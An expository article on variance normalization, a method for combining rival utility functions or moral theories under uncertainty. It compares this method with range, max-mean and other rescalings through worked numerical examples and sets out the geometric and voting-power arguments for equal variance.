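# Variance normalization of rival utility functions and the choice of reference distribution

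## Why rival value hypotheses need a common scale

Variance normalization is a method for combining several utility functions when an agent does not know which one it should follow. A utility function assigns a number to each possible action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. The method rescales the candidate functions so that they all have the same spread, measured by variance. The agent then adds them together, giving more weight to the more likely candidates. Moral philosophers developed the method for people unsure which ethical theory is right, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it for artificial agents.

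Suppose an agent must choose among several options, which are things it can do now, but is unsure what it ought to pursue. It might be that only total happiness matters, or that certain rules hold even when following them reduces happiness. Each of these candidates is a value hypothesis (philosophers usually say "theory") and is represented by a utility function. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to that hypothesis being right. Daniel Dewey proposed building artificial agents along these lines in *Learning What to Value* (2011). According to LessWrong's page on *value learning*, Dewey's agent starts with "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's experience so far.

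Such an agent can choose by a credence-weighted sum. If its credences are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and the matching utility functions are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, then an option *a* scores

p₁u₁(*a*) + p₂u₂(*a*) + … + pₙuₙ(*a*),

and the agent takes the option with the highest score. This is ordinary expected utility, extended from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about values. The literature on moral uncertainty calls it maximizing expected choice-worthiness, where choice-worthiness means the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

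The simpler rule of following only the likeliest hypothesis ignores stakes, the differences in utility between options on a given hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and who could do a human being a very slight favor that would massively harm those animals. On the likeliest hypothesis, the person should do the favor, but doing it looks reckless. The weighted sum includes stakes as well as credences, but this works only if the stakes of different hypotheses are in the same units.

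### The arbitrary unit

Rival value hypotheses do not come with a common scale. Suppose a hypothesis ranks all options, including gambles, and the ranking obeys the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). Then there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that multiplying this function by any positive number, or adding any number to it, gives another function that represents the same preferences. Only the ratios between differences in utility stay fixed. For example, if three options have utilities 10, 9 and 0, the gap between best and worst is ten times the gap between best and middle. Multiplying by 7 and adding 3 gives utilities of 73, 66 and 3, with gaps of 70 and 7, so the ratio is still ten to one. Nothing in the hypothesis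 favors one set of numbers over the other.

Variance normalization needs hypotheses that fix the ratios between differences in value, and some moral theories do not. Kantian ethics, for example, sorts acts by whether they violate a principle and does not specify how many times worse murder is than lying.

The added number is harmless, as Stuart Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison: Simple Theory*. Adding a constant *c* to u₁ raises the score of every option by the same amount, p₁*c*, so the ranking of options stays put. Multiplication is another matter. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the trouble with the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. With a group of five, their utilities look like this:

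| | Divert (one person hit) | Do nothing (five people hit) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Rule against causing harm | −1 | 0 |
| The same rule, multiplied by 10 | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in the rule. With the rule's original numbers, diverting scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 0 = −3, so the agent diverts. If the rule's numbers are multiplied by ten, diverting drops to −4.6 while doing nothing stays at −3, so the agent does nothing. The agent diverts if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20% with the first set of numbers, but above about 71% with the second. Yet both sets of numbers for the rule describe the same ranking. Ecoffet and Lehman compare this to measuring one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where the theory with the smaller unit has larger numbers and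 so dominates the sum.

### How the least likely hypothesis can win

Armstrong, who had worked on the problem with Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, pushes this to an extreme in *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison* (2018). The example has three hypotheses about the value of a population. On average utilitarianism, a world is as good as the average utility of its people. On total utilitarianism, it is as good as the sum. On "exponential utilitarianism", which Armstrong made up for the purpose, one takes the average and doubles it once for every person alive. In an otherwise empty universe the agent can create one of three populations:

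| Option | Average | Total | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with utility 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 people with utility 1 each | 1 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 people with utility 0.000001 each | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁴ |

With 99% credence in average utilitarianism and 1% in total utilitarianism, the single person scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 and the thousand people score 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so the hypothesis with only 1% credence determines the choice between the first two options. If we then add the third option and move 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of one percent credence from total to exponential utilitarianism, the ten thousand barely happy people score roughly 2 × 10²⁹⁰² and win by an enormous margin. Yet their world is the worst of the three on both average and total utilitarianism, which together hold practically all the credence.

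The outcome depends entirely on the units. Dividing the exponential column by 10³⁰⁰⁴ leaves that hypothesis's preferences unchanged but makes its influence negligible, so the thousand people win with 10.99. Dividing the total column by 11 as well makes the single person win. Each of the three options wins under some choice of units, with the same hypotheses and credences.

Average and total utilitarianism do not determine how their units should be matched. The units in the table match them in a world with one person, where the average and the sum are the same number and the two views therefore agree. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) work out the consequences of this choice in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Because the real world holds billions of people, the stakes become enormous for total utilitarianism and tiny for average utilitarianism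 in nearly every real decision that affects the number of people, and the total view nearly always prevails. But one could just as well match the units at some vast population, say 10¹⁰⁰ people, and then the average view nearly always prevails, even for an agent with much higher credence in the total view.

Even a single matching rule can give inconsistent exchange rates between two theories. MacAskill and colleagues test one on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits count for more when they go to people who are worse off. The rule treats the value of saving a second life as a shared unit, because both views hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give each of two people nine more years, and let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length. If both people are sixteen, saving the second adds 25 − 16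 = 9 units on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on prioritarianism, an exchange rate of nine to one. If both are sixty-four, the utilitarian gain is still 9 but the prioritarian gain is about half a unit, so the exchange rate nearly doubles.

Matching works for some pairs of hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who is sure that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does too. A unit of welfare can naturally count the same on both hypotheses. Such overlap is hard to find between, say, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, conclude that the problem has no solution and that agents should not take weighted sums over moral theories. Normalization is an alternative that ignores what the hypotheses are about and sets the units using only the shape of the utility functions.

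### Mean, variance and reference distribution

Spread is the feature of the shape that matters here. Measuring the spread of a hypothesis's utilities requires a reference distribution, which is a set of items with weights that add up to 1. The items may be options, outcomes (ways things can turn out), or policies (rules for what to do in every situation). The weights on these items are separate from the agent's credences, which apply to the hypotheses.

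Given a reference distribution, the mean of a utility function is the weighted average of its values. The variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from the mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the utility function.

After multiplication by ten, the rule against causing harm assigns a utility of −10 to diverting the trolley and 0 to doing nothing. With a weight of ½ on each option, the mean is −5, both values lie 5 away from it, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Before multiplication, the utilities are −1 and 0, and the standard deviation is 0.5. Multiplying a utility function by ten therefore multiplies its standard deviation by ten. Because the standard deviation changes by the same arbitrary factor that caused the problem, it is a candidate for a common yardstick.

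If the weights change to 0.1 on diverting and 0.9 on doing nothing, while the utilities stay at −10 and 0, the mean becomes −1. The distances from the mean are 9 and 1, so the variance is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The spread has shrunk by two fifths, although the utility function is the same. With only two items, reweighting changes the spread of every utility function in the same proportion, so the hypotheses' relative spreads stay the same. With three or more, it can shrink one hypothesis's spread and enlarge another's, so the weights can affect what the agent does.

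A utility function has no variance on its own, because it assigns values to options without settling which options to include or how heavily each should count. Including every possible option with equal weight is impossible, since there are infinitely many and the same positive weight on each cannot add up to 1. Some unequal weighting, which mathematicians call a measure, has to come from outside the hypotheses. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who invented the method, acknowledge that their accounts are not well specified without a measure over all possible options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a drawback, since it is not obvious that any choice of measure has a principled basis.

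### What a normalization may claim to do

Rescaling two utility functions to the same spread is simple, but people can mean different things by it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three aims, which they explain through the older problem of comparing different people's preferences.

A normalization can be a claim about how hypotheses really compare. For people, the analogous claim would be that the gap between the best and worst possible lives really is the same for everyone.

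A common scale may prescribe how to weigh value hypotheses, whatever the true comparison between them is. Suppose one person, a "utility monster", has vastly stronger preferences than anyone else. One could accept that the preferences are that strong, but scale them down because it seems unfair to let them settle every collective decision. A similar value hypothesis might be a near-absolute ban on lying, which only a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives could override. If the hypotheses are scaled so that a life has the same value under each, a credence of 0.0001% in this ban is enough to forbid a lie that would save billions of people.

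A normalization may supply a scale where none exists. For example, voters can reach a decision by scoring each candidate from 0 to 10 without assuming that one voter's 10 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's.

The case for treating hypotheses evenly is weakest when normalization is meant to report how they actually compare. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected to an earlier proposal of this kind that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if a situation has low stakes on some theory, one should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli about hypotheses that can really be compared. They reserve variance voting, their name for choosing by the credence-weighted sum of variance-normalized utilities, for hypotheses that cannot be. The objection has little force there, because if there is no fact about how two hypotheses compare, it makes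 no sense to say that the stakes are generally higher on one than on the other. Using normalization to prescribe weights requires a further argument, since the agent would knowingly depart from the true stakes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord did not settle on an aim for normalization in their joint article, and they disagreed about whether equal say, the idea that equally likely hypotheses should have equal influence, bears on how theories actually compare.

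The aim of a normalization also limits the choice of reference distribution. How two hypotheses really compare cannot depend on which options are available or what the agent has just learned, so a normalization meant to report that comparison needs a reference distribution that stays the same across decisions. A scale meant only for making a decision can vary more from one decision to the next.

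## How variance normalization works and how it differs from other rescalings

Variance normalization converts each hypothesis's utilities into z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the mean. Statisticians use z-scores to compare quantities with different units, such as height and weight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sum up their approach to incomparable theories as "compare them via their z-scores".

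### The procedure

If some hypotheses already share a scale, the agent merges them first. Ecoffet and Lehman add these up with credences as weights and treat the result as a single "virtual" theory. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. Fix a reference distribution, with weight m(*a*) on each item *a*.
2. For each hypothesis *i*, compute the mean μᵢ = Σ m(*a*)uᵢ(*a*) and the standard deviation σᵢ = √[Σ m(*a*)(uᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ)²].
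3. Convert each utility to a z-score, zᵢ(*a*) = (uᵢ(*a*) − μᵢ)/σᵢ.
4. Give each available option the score p₁z₁(*a*) + … + pₙzₙ(*a*), where the p's are the credences.
5. Choose the option with the highest score.

Under variance normalization, each hypothesis's scale depends only on its own utilities and the reference distribution. In bargaining methods, which also do without a common scale, a hypothesis's scale can depend on the rival hypotheses as well.

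An example from MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, the doctoral thesis that contains an early statement of variance voting, has three options and two hypotheses with 50% credence each. With equal weight on the three options, the standard deviations are about 4.5 and 45, and the procedure gives these scores:

| Option | Utility on H1 | Utility on H2 | z-score on H1 | z-score on H2 | Score |
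|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

The raw numbers would have given A 5, B 49.5 and C 50, so C would have won because H2's numbers happen to be ten times as large. After rescaling, B wins comfortably because it is nearly the best option on both hypotheses, while A and C are each the worst on one. A ranked vote would produce a three-way tie, since rankings don't show how close B comes to the top.

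Subtracting the mean is optional, since adding a constant to a utility function never changes the ranking of the options. Without the subtraction, the score in step 4 is

(p₁/σ₁)u₁(*a*) + … + (pₙ/σₙ)uₙ(*a*).

Variance voting is therefore still a weighted sum of the original utilities, but with each credence divided by a standard deviation.

A hypothesis on which all items are equally good has a standard deviation of zero, so step 3 would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave its utilities unchanged, which is harmless because such a hypothesis adds the same number to every option's score whatever its scale. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the special case in their software by dividing by √(σ² + ε), where ε is one millionth. The result then depends slightly on the original units. A hypothesis with a standard deviation of 0.001 is rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.71 instead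 of 1, while one with a standard deviation of 5 is practically unaffected.

### Five other ways to measure spread

Other methods follow the same steps but divide by a different measure of spread. In the formulas below, μ is the mean of the utility function u over the reference distribution:

| Method | Divide u by |
|---|---|
| Variance | √[average of (u(*a*) − μ)²] |
| Range | max u − min u |
| Mean-min | μ − min u |
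| Max-mean | max u − μ |
| Mean absolute difference | average of ∣u(*a*) − u(*b*)∣, with *a* and *b* drawn independently |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average of ∣u(*a*) − median of u∣ |

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000, calling it the "Principle of Equity among Moral Theories". It treats each theory's best available act as equally right and each theory's worst as equally wrong. Lockhart compared this to an election, in which every qualified voter's ballot counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

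In economics, where the utility functions belong to different people, the same method is called the "zero-one rule", and adding up the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, place relative utilitarianism in a small family of sums whose utilities share a common unit. But the same preferences can allow several such units, and Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing among them requires further economic or normative considerations.

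Mean-min and max-mean first appeared in the literature in objections to range normalization. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that the zero-one rule has no special claim to fairness, because one could equally assign 0 to the worst alternative and 1 to the sum of the utilities of all alternatives. With *n* equally weighted alternatives and the worst at 0, the sum is *n* times the mean, so this rule fixes the distance from the worst alternative to the mean. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli likewise called Lockhart's principle arbitrary and asked why one should not equalize the mean and the maximum instead. Neither Sen nor Sepielli was recommending the alternative he described, but Stuart Armstrong later favored max-mean for his own reasons.

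Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduced the remaining three methods, including variance normalization. They reply to the charge of arbitrariness that measures of spread can be tested by whether they give the utility functions equal say, and that only some pass.

Kenneth Arrow raised a different complaint about the zero-one rule in 1951. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that he called it "extremely unsatisfactory" because dominated options, which are worse than some alternative for one party and better for none, can change the result. Suppose hypothesis 1 has 55% credence and values A at 1 and B at 0, while hypothesis 2 has 45% credence and values A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Now add an option D, worth −9 on hypothesis 1 and 0 on hypothesis 2. A dominates D, but adding D stretches the range of hypothesis 1 from 1 to 10. After rescaling, the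 gap between A and B on that hypothesis shrinks to 0.1, so B wins.

Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this by measuring the range over undominated options only, which makes A win again. Variance normalization has the same problem if the reference distribution weights the available options equally. Adding D then raises the standard deviation of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 4.5 and barely changes that of hypothesis 2, so B wins here too.

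Variance has an advantage over range when a hypothesis sets no upper limit on value. Suppose the reference distribution puts weight ½ on saving one life, ¼ on saving two, ⅛ on saving three, and so on. There is no best item, so range and max-mean have nothing finite to divide by, but the standard deviation is about 1.41. MacAskill and colleagues count this in favor of variance in *Moral Uncertainty*. Variance works for many unbounded theories but not all. It fails, for example, if the value doubles at each step while the weight halves, because then even the mean is infinite.

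### Four shapes of utility function

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the methods on four types of theory. On a Bipolar theory, options fall into two groups, with little or no difference in value within each. An example is a view on which violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible. On an Outlier theory, most options are about equally good, but a few are extremely good and a few extremely bad. A Top-Heavy theory has most options near the top and a few terrible ones. A Bottom-Heavy theory has most options near the bottom and a few superb ones.

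A small numerical version has ten equally likely options:

- Bipolar: five options at 0 and five at 1.
- Outlier: one at −1, eight at 0 and one at 1.
- Top-Heavy: one at −1 and nine at 0.
- Bottom-Heavy: nine at 0 and one at 1.

This table gives the distance from the best option to the worst after rescaling:

| Method | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
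| Max-mean | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.11 |
| Mean-min | 2 | 2 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Variance | 2 | 4.47 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Deviation from the median | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Range normalization depends only on the highest and lowest utilities. If an agent chooses between two of the ten options, there are 45 possible pairs. On Bipolar, 25 of those pairs differ by the full distance from best to worst, while on Outlier only one does. Giving both the same range therefore gives Bipolar far more influence overall.

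Max-mean makes the distance between the outlying option and the ordinary ones nine times as large on Top-Heavy as on Bottom-Heavy, even though each is the other turned upside down. If one option is the single terrible one on Top-Heavy and the single superb one on Bottom-Heavy, and the alternative is ordinary on both, max-mean picks the first option only if the credence in Bottom-Heavy is above 90%, whereas variance picks it above 50%. Mean-min has the opposite bias. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods because they see no case for treating rare, extremely good outcomes differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

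The methods in the last three rows treat the mirror images alike and give Bipolar the smallest distance. They differ in how much they scale up a hypothesis whose stakes are only rarely large. Variance normalization sets the variance to 1. Since the variance is half the average squared difference in utility between two independently drawn items, that average is always 2. Under Bipolar, two draws differ by 2 half the time, so the average is ½ × 2² = 2. Under Top-Heavy, they differ by 3.33 18% of the time, and 0.18 × 3.33² is also 2.

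Normalizing by mean absolute difference equalizes the average difference between two draws, rather than the average squared difference. Two draws differ 2.8 times as often on Bipolar as on Top-Heavy, so when they do differ, the difference must be 2.8 times as large on Top-Heavy (5.56 against 2). Normalizing by mean absolute deviation from the median makes the difference on Top-Heavy even larger. The median there is an ordinary option, so only the one terrible option in ten deviates from it, and its deviation must be 10 for the average to be 1.

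The distance in the Outlier column covers two steps, from terrible to ordinary and from ordinary to superb. Under variance normalization, each step is 2.24, less than the single step of 3.33 on Top-Heavy, so the larger total does not mean that Outlier has more influence in a typical choice.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that intuition does not settle which of these three methods treats the four shapes correctly. They rely on formal proofs to single out variance normalization.

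### Sophie and the murderer at the door

Their main case against range normalization concerns an agent named Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 99% in a version of utilitarianism with limits on value, where the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying, as the utilitarian theory requires.

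The absolutist theory is Bipolar, with permitted acts at the top of its scale and forbidden acts at the bottom. Range normalization gives the absolutist and utilitarian scales the same length, which we can set to 1. Telling the lie is then a loss of 1 on the absolutist scale. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If a life of agony is as far below zero as a happy life is above it, the scale covers 20 billion lives, and saving a family of five is a gain of 5 parts in 20 billion, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Weighted by Sophie's credences, the lie has an expected gain of 0.99 × 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and an expected loss of 0.01 × 1, so she should tell the truth. She could lie only to save more than about 200 million people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the lie would remain forbidden even if her credence in the absolutist theory were 0.000001%, which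 they find incredible.

The case counts against range normalization over all the options an agent might ever face, but Lockhart's own version rescales within each decision. With only two options, lying and not lying, both hypotheses would then have a stake of 1, so the choice would follow the hypothesis with 99% credence.

Variance normalization helps Sophie only if the reference distribution puts very little weight on the extremes. Suppose half of all options involve a forbidden act. The absolutist theory then has a standard deviation of 0.5 and ranks lying two standard deviations below not lying. Saving five people outweighs this if 0.99 × 5/σ > 0.01 × 2, so the utilitarian standard deviation σ must be below about 250 lives.

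Squaring makes that condition hard to meet. If options with ten billion lives at stake have a combined weight of 10⁻¹⁵, they alone contribute 10⁻¹⁵ × (10¹⁰)² = 100,000 to the variance. The standard deviation is then at least 316, and Sophie must again tell the truth. Under mean absolute difference, those options would need a weight of about one in 80 million to have the same effect. So the shape of a theory does not by itself prevent the 1% from determining what Sophie should do, and the answer depends heavily on how much weight the reference distribution gives the most extreme options.

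### Armstrong's case for max-mean

Armstrong preferred max-mean. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the reference distribution is over policies, so the mean is the expected utility of a policy picked at random and the maximum is that of the best policy. Armstrong argues that the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best. Max-mean makes this improvement equally large for every hypothesis.

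The gap between the maximum and the mean is also the most utility that an agent who knew nothing about its own utility function would give up to learn it, as Armstrong observes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*. Without that knowledge, the agent could do no better than act at random, which would give it the mean. If it learned the function, it could get the maximum.

Armstrong's 2019 post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* extends the idea to other methods, where paying means accepting a loss of utility elsewhere. Range is the most an agent would pay to take control away from a nemesis who would otherwise bring about the worst result. Mean-min is what it would pay to replace the nemesis with random choice. Mean absolute difference is what it would pay, on average, to swap the worse of two randomly drawn outcomes for the better. Variance does not fit this scheme because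 it depends on squared utilities, and Armstrong admitted not fully understanding what it means. Range had the best formal properties of the methods compared, but Armstrong doubted that the worst possible result should matter at all, since it seems to leave the agent open to extortion.

This reasoning explains why max-mean treats Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy so differently. On Top-Heavy, a random choice among the ten options is on average only 0.1 worse than the best. Max-mean scales that 0.1 up to 1, which puts the one terrible option 10 units below the rest. On Bottom-Heavy, a random choice is on average 0.9 worse than the best, so the utilities need hardly any scaling. Max-mean thus gives each hypothesis the same gain from replacing a random choice with the best option. As a result, a hypothesis on which a random choice already does well can overrule a much likelier one when the two conflict.

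In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, also from 2019, Armstrong came to doubt the random policy itself. It is unclear whether the policy means producing random outputs or picking at random among outcomes. If an agent acts by typing a command, and random typing produces one command twice as often as another, it is unclear whether the first should count double. A random policy also includes actions that would be senseless on every hypothesis. Armstrong proposed measuring the gap from the random dictator policy instead, which picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by credence, and then does what is best by that hypothesis.

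## The arguments that equal variance gives equal influence

The main reason to normalize by variance rather than another measure of spread is the principle of equal say, which holds that equally likely hypotheses should have equal influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make this principle precise in two ways, one geometric and one borrowed from voting theory, and argue that equal variance is the most natural result of both. Cotton-Barratt also argued in 2013 that variance normalization discourages people from exaggerating their preferences.

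### Equal say and the fairness objection

The motive for equal say is neutrality about which hypothesis is right. An agent that is nearly certain of any hypothesis should not regularly do things that are very bad according to that hypothesis.

On the near-absolutist view, one may lie only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If a life has the same value on every hypothesis, 0.0001% credence in this view is enough to override utilitarianism. An agent could lie to save ten billion people only if her credence in the view were below about 10⁻⁹⁰.

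Variance normalization removes the effect of the enormous number, so replacing 10¹⁰⁰ with 10²⁰⁰ would make no difference. If half the options in the reference distribution involve a lie, the view's standard deviation is half the gap between lying and not lying, so a lie lowers the view's utility by two standard deviations however wide the gap is. After weighting by credence, that is two millionths of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation of utilitarianism is a million lives, the agent may lie to save three people.

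Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain Sepielli's objection that one cannot be unfair to a theory. Someone who calls a decision "unfair" to Kantian ethics might mean that the agent had too little credence in it. But if the agent's credence is right and Kantian ethics loses because little is at stake according to it, there are no grounds for complaint.

The objection is convincing when the hypotheses share a unit. Suppose an agent is sure that welfare has value and 50% confident that beauty does too. If beauty has value, a unit of it is worth as much as a unit of welfare, so in expectation beauty should count half as much as welfare. Suppose also that the amounts of welfare and beauty vary equally across the reference distribution and are uncorrelated. The hypothesis that values both then has √2 times the standard deviation of the one that values welfare alone. Normalizing shrinks it by that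 factor, so beauty counts only 0.41 times as much as welfare, merely because more is at stake under the hypothesis that includes it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that even if equal say is irrelevant to how theories really compare, it clearly matters for the other two aims of normalization, which are to prescribe weights and to supply a scale where none exists.

Neither aim depends on theories having interests, so the reply answers the objection as stated. But equal say protects less than it may seem to against unlikely hypotheses with gigantic stakes. It equalizes influence over all decisions taken together, so a hypothesis with rare but extreme stakes can still determine the few decisions where those stakes arise.

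### Distance from indifference

The geometric argument treats a utility function over *n* options as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each option. With two options, A and B, the horizontal coordinate is the utility of A and the vertical coordinate is the utility of B. Functions that value A and B equally lie on a diagonal line. A hypothesis on this line has no effect on the choice. Scaling down any other hypothesis moves it toward the line and reduces its effect, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the distance from the line to measure how much say a hypothesis has. They give three examples, for which the standard deviations and distances are as follows:

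| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Standard deviation | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.54 |
| T2 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| T3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.12 |

Each distance is √2 times the standard deviation. With *n* options, the shortest path from a function u to the line of indifferent functions meets the line at a right angle. It ends at the function that gives every option the mean utility μ. The distance is therefore

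√[Σ(u(*a*) − μ)²] = σ√*n*.

The paper's appendix drops the factor √*n* and equates the distance with the standard deviation. This is harmless as long as all the hypotheses cover the same *n* options, because the factor is then the same for each. Giving T1, T2 and T3 equal influence means dividing them by 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, which is variance normalization.

The result depends on measuring distance in the ordinary, Euclidean way. Mathematicians also use other notions of distance, and these lead to other normalizations. For a hypothesis that assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to three options, the results are:

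| Distance between two functions | Nearest indifferent function | Distance to it | What equal distance equalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the summed squared differences (Euclidean) | 6.33 for every option | 7.79 | Variance |
| Sum of the absolute differences | 9 for every option | 10 | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest single difference | 5 for every option | 5 | Range |

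The sum of absolute differences is smallest at the median, which is 9 here. The largest absolute difference is smallest at the midpoint between the best and worst utilities, where it is half the range.

These notions of distance imply different ways of adding up influence over several options. Suppose there are 100 options. One hypothesis gives a single option a utility of 1 and the rest 0, while another gives two options a utility of 1 and the rest 0. The second hypothesis is twice as far from indifference as the first by the sum of absolute differences, about 1.41 times as far by Euclidean distance, and equally far by the largest difference. The principle of equal say does not determine which measure of influence is right.

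Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favor Euclidean distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating the space changes no distances. They accept that this does not settle the matter. A rotation replaces the utilities of single options with blends of several, and it is hard to see why ethics should require us to treat the two alike. The geometry still gives a reason to reject max-mean and mean-min. They scale a hypothesis differently from the same hypothesis with every utility's sign reversed, although the two are equally far from indifference on any of these notions of distance.

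A theorem from voting theory singles out the same rescaling, though for another purpose. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) wanted a neutral way to generate random voters, so they needed a measure of the distance between two voters' preferences. They required that relabeling the options leave distances unchanged, and that the shortest path from one set of preferences to another preserve whatever the two have in common. For example, if Alice and Betty both prefer one gamble to another, Alice should keep that preference throughout as Betty gradually persuades her to agree on everything else.

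The theorem in *Geometry on the Utility Space* concerns Riemannian metrics, which measure distance along a smooth surface. With four or more options, only one such metric meets both conditions, apart from a choice of unit. To obtain it, one shifts each utility function to a mean of zero, rescales it so that its squared values add up to 1, and measures distance along the resulting sphere. With equal weights on the options, this rescaling gives every function the same variance. With three options, a distance based on range normalization also meets the conditions.

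Durand and colleagues stress that their theorem does not address comparisons of utility between people. They measure the distance between two sets of preferences as an angle that depends only on the correlation between the two utility functions. In their example, one person's utilities for three candidates are 0, 0.71 and −0.71, and another's are 0.57, 0.22 and −0.79. The correlation is 0.72 and the angle is about 44 degrees. Multiplying the second person's numbers by 1,000 would not change the angle, but would let that person dominate a sum of utilities. The theorem therefore does not determine how strongly an agent should weight each hypothesis.

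### Adding a sliver of credence

The other argument starts from voting power, which voting theory defines as the chance that a voter's vote decides the election, assuming that all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Hypotheses have credences instead of one vote each, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine splitting the agent's credence equally among many voters. Ten voters would be enough if every credence were a multiple of 10%, and a hundred if every credence were a multiple of 1%. In the limit, each voter represents a tiny share of credence, and the question becomes how much influence a hypothesis gains from its first share.

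Suppose the agent's existing credences already give each option a background score. The agent then moves a small credence *p* to a new hypothesis and reduces all its other credences in proportion. Consider two options, where the new hypothesis prefers A by a stake of *t* and the background scores favor B by a margin of *s*. The sliver changes the choice from B to A if

*pt* > (1 − *p*)*s*.

For small *p*, this means that *s* must lie between zero and roughly *pt*. Since the agent is supposed to be ignorant of the background scores, *s* is random. Let *f* be its probability density near zero, which measures how common near-ties are. Then:

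- The sliver changes the decision with probability of about *fpt*, which is proportional to the stake.
- When it does, the new hypothesis gains *t*, so its expected gain is about *fpt*², which is proportional to the square of the stake.

For example, if *f* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.01, a stake of 1 gives a 0.1% chance of changing the decision and an expected gain of 0.001. A stake of 3 gives a 0.3% chance and an expected gain of 0.009.

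With more than two options, the sliver could affect a choice among three or more at once, but the probability of this shrinks with *p*² and disappears in the limit. It is therefore enough to average over pairs of options. The average stake is the mean absolute difference, so equalizing the chance of being decisive requires equal mean absolute difference. The average squared stake is twice the variance, so equalizing the expected gain requires equal variance.

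The two standards differ on the ten-option Bipolar and Top-Heavy hypotheses from the comparison of methods. Variance normalization gives the hypotheses equal expected gains, but the average stake is 1 on Bipolar and 0.6 on Top-Heavy. A small credence in Top-Heavy therefore changes the decision only 60% as often as the same credence in Bipolar.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the expected gain is a better measure than the chance of being decisive. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether someone gets pricked with a pin matters far less than deciding whether a million people die. Voting theorists usually count only the chance of being decisive because they have no information about how strongly voters feel, but these value hypotheses specify how much better one option is than another.

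Measuring the gain brings back the problem of units, because a hypothesis has no natural unit for it. The paper's solution is to measure the gain on the same scale the agent uses for its decisions. If the decision scale multiplies a hypothesis's utilities by *k* and the measuring scale multiplies them by *m*, the expected gain is proportional to *km* times the variance. When *k* and *m* are the same, the expected gain is equal for all hypotheses only if *k* is proportional to 1/σ.

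The conclusion depends on this requirement. If we measured gains as a fraction of each hypothesis's range, *m* would be 1/range, and equal gains would require *k* to be proportional to the range divided by the variance. Still, the requirement provides a test that range normalization fails. If we give Bipolar and Outlier the same range and measure gains on that scale, a small amount of credence produces a gain five times as large for Bipolar as for Outlier.

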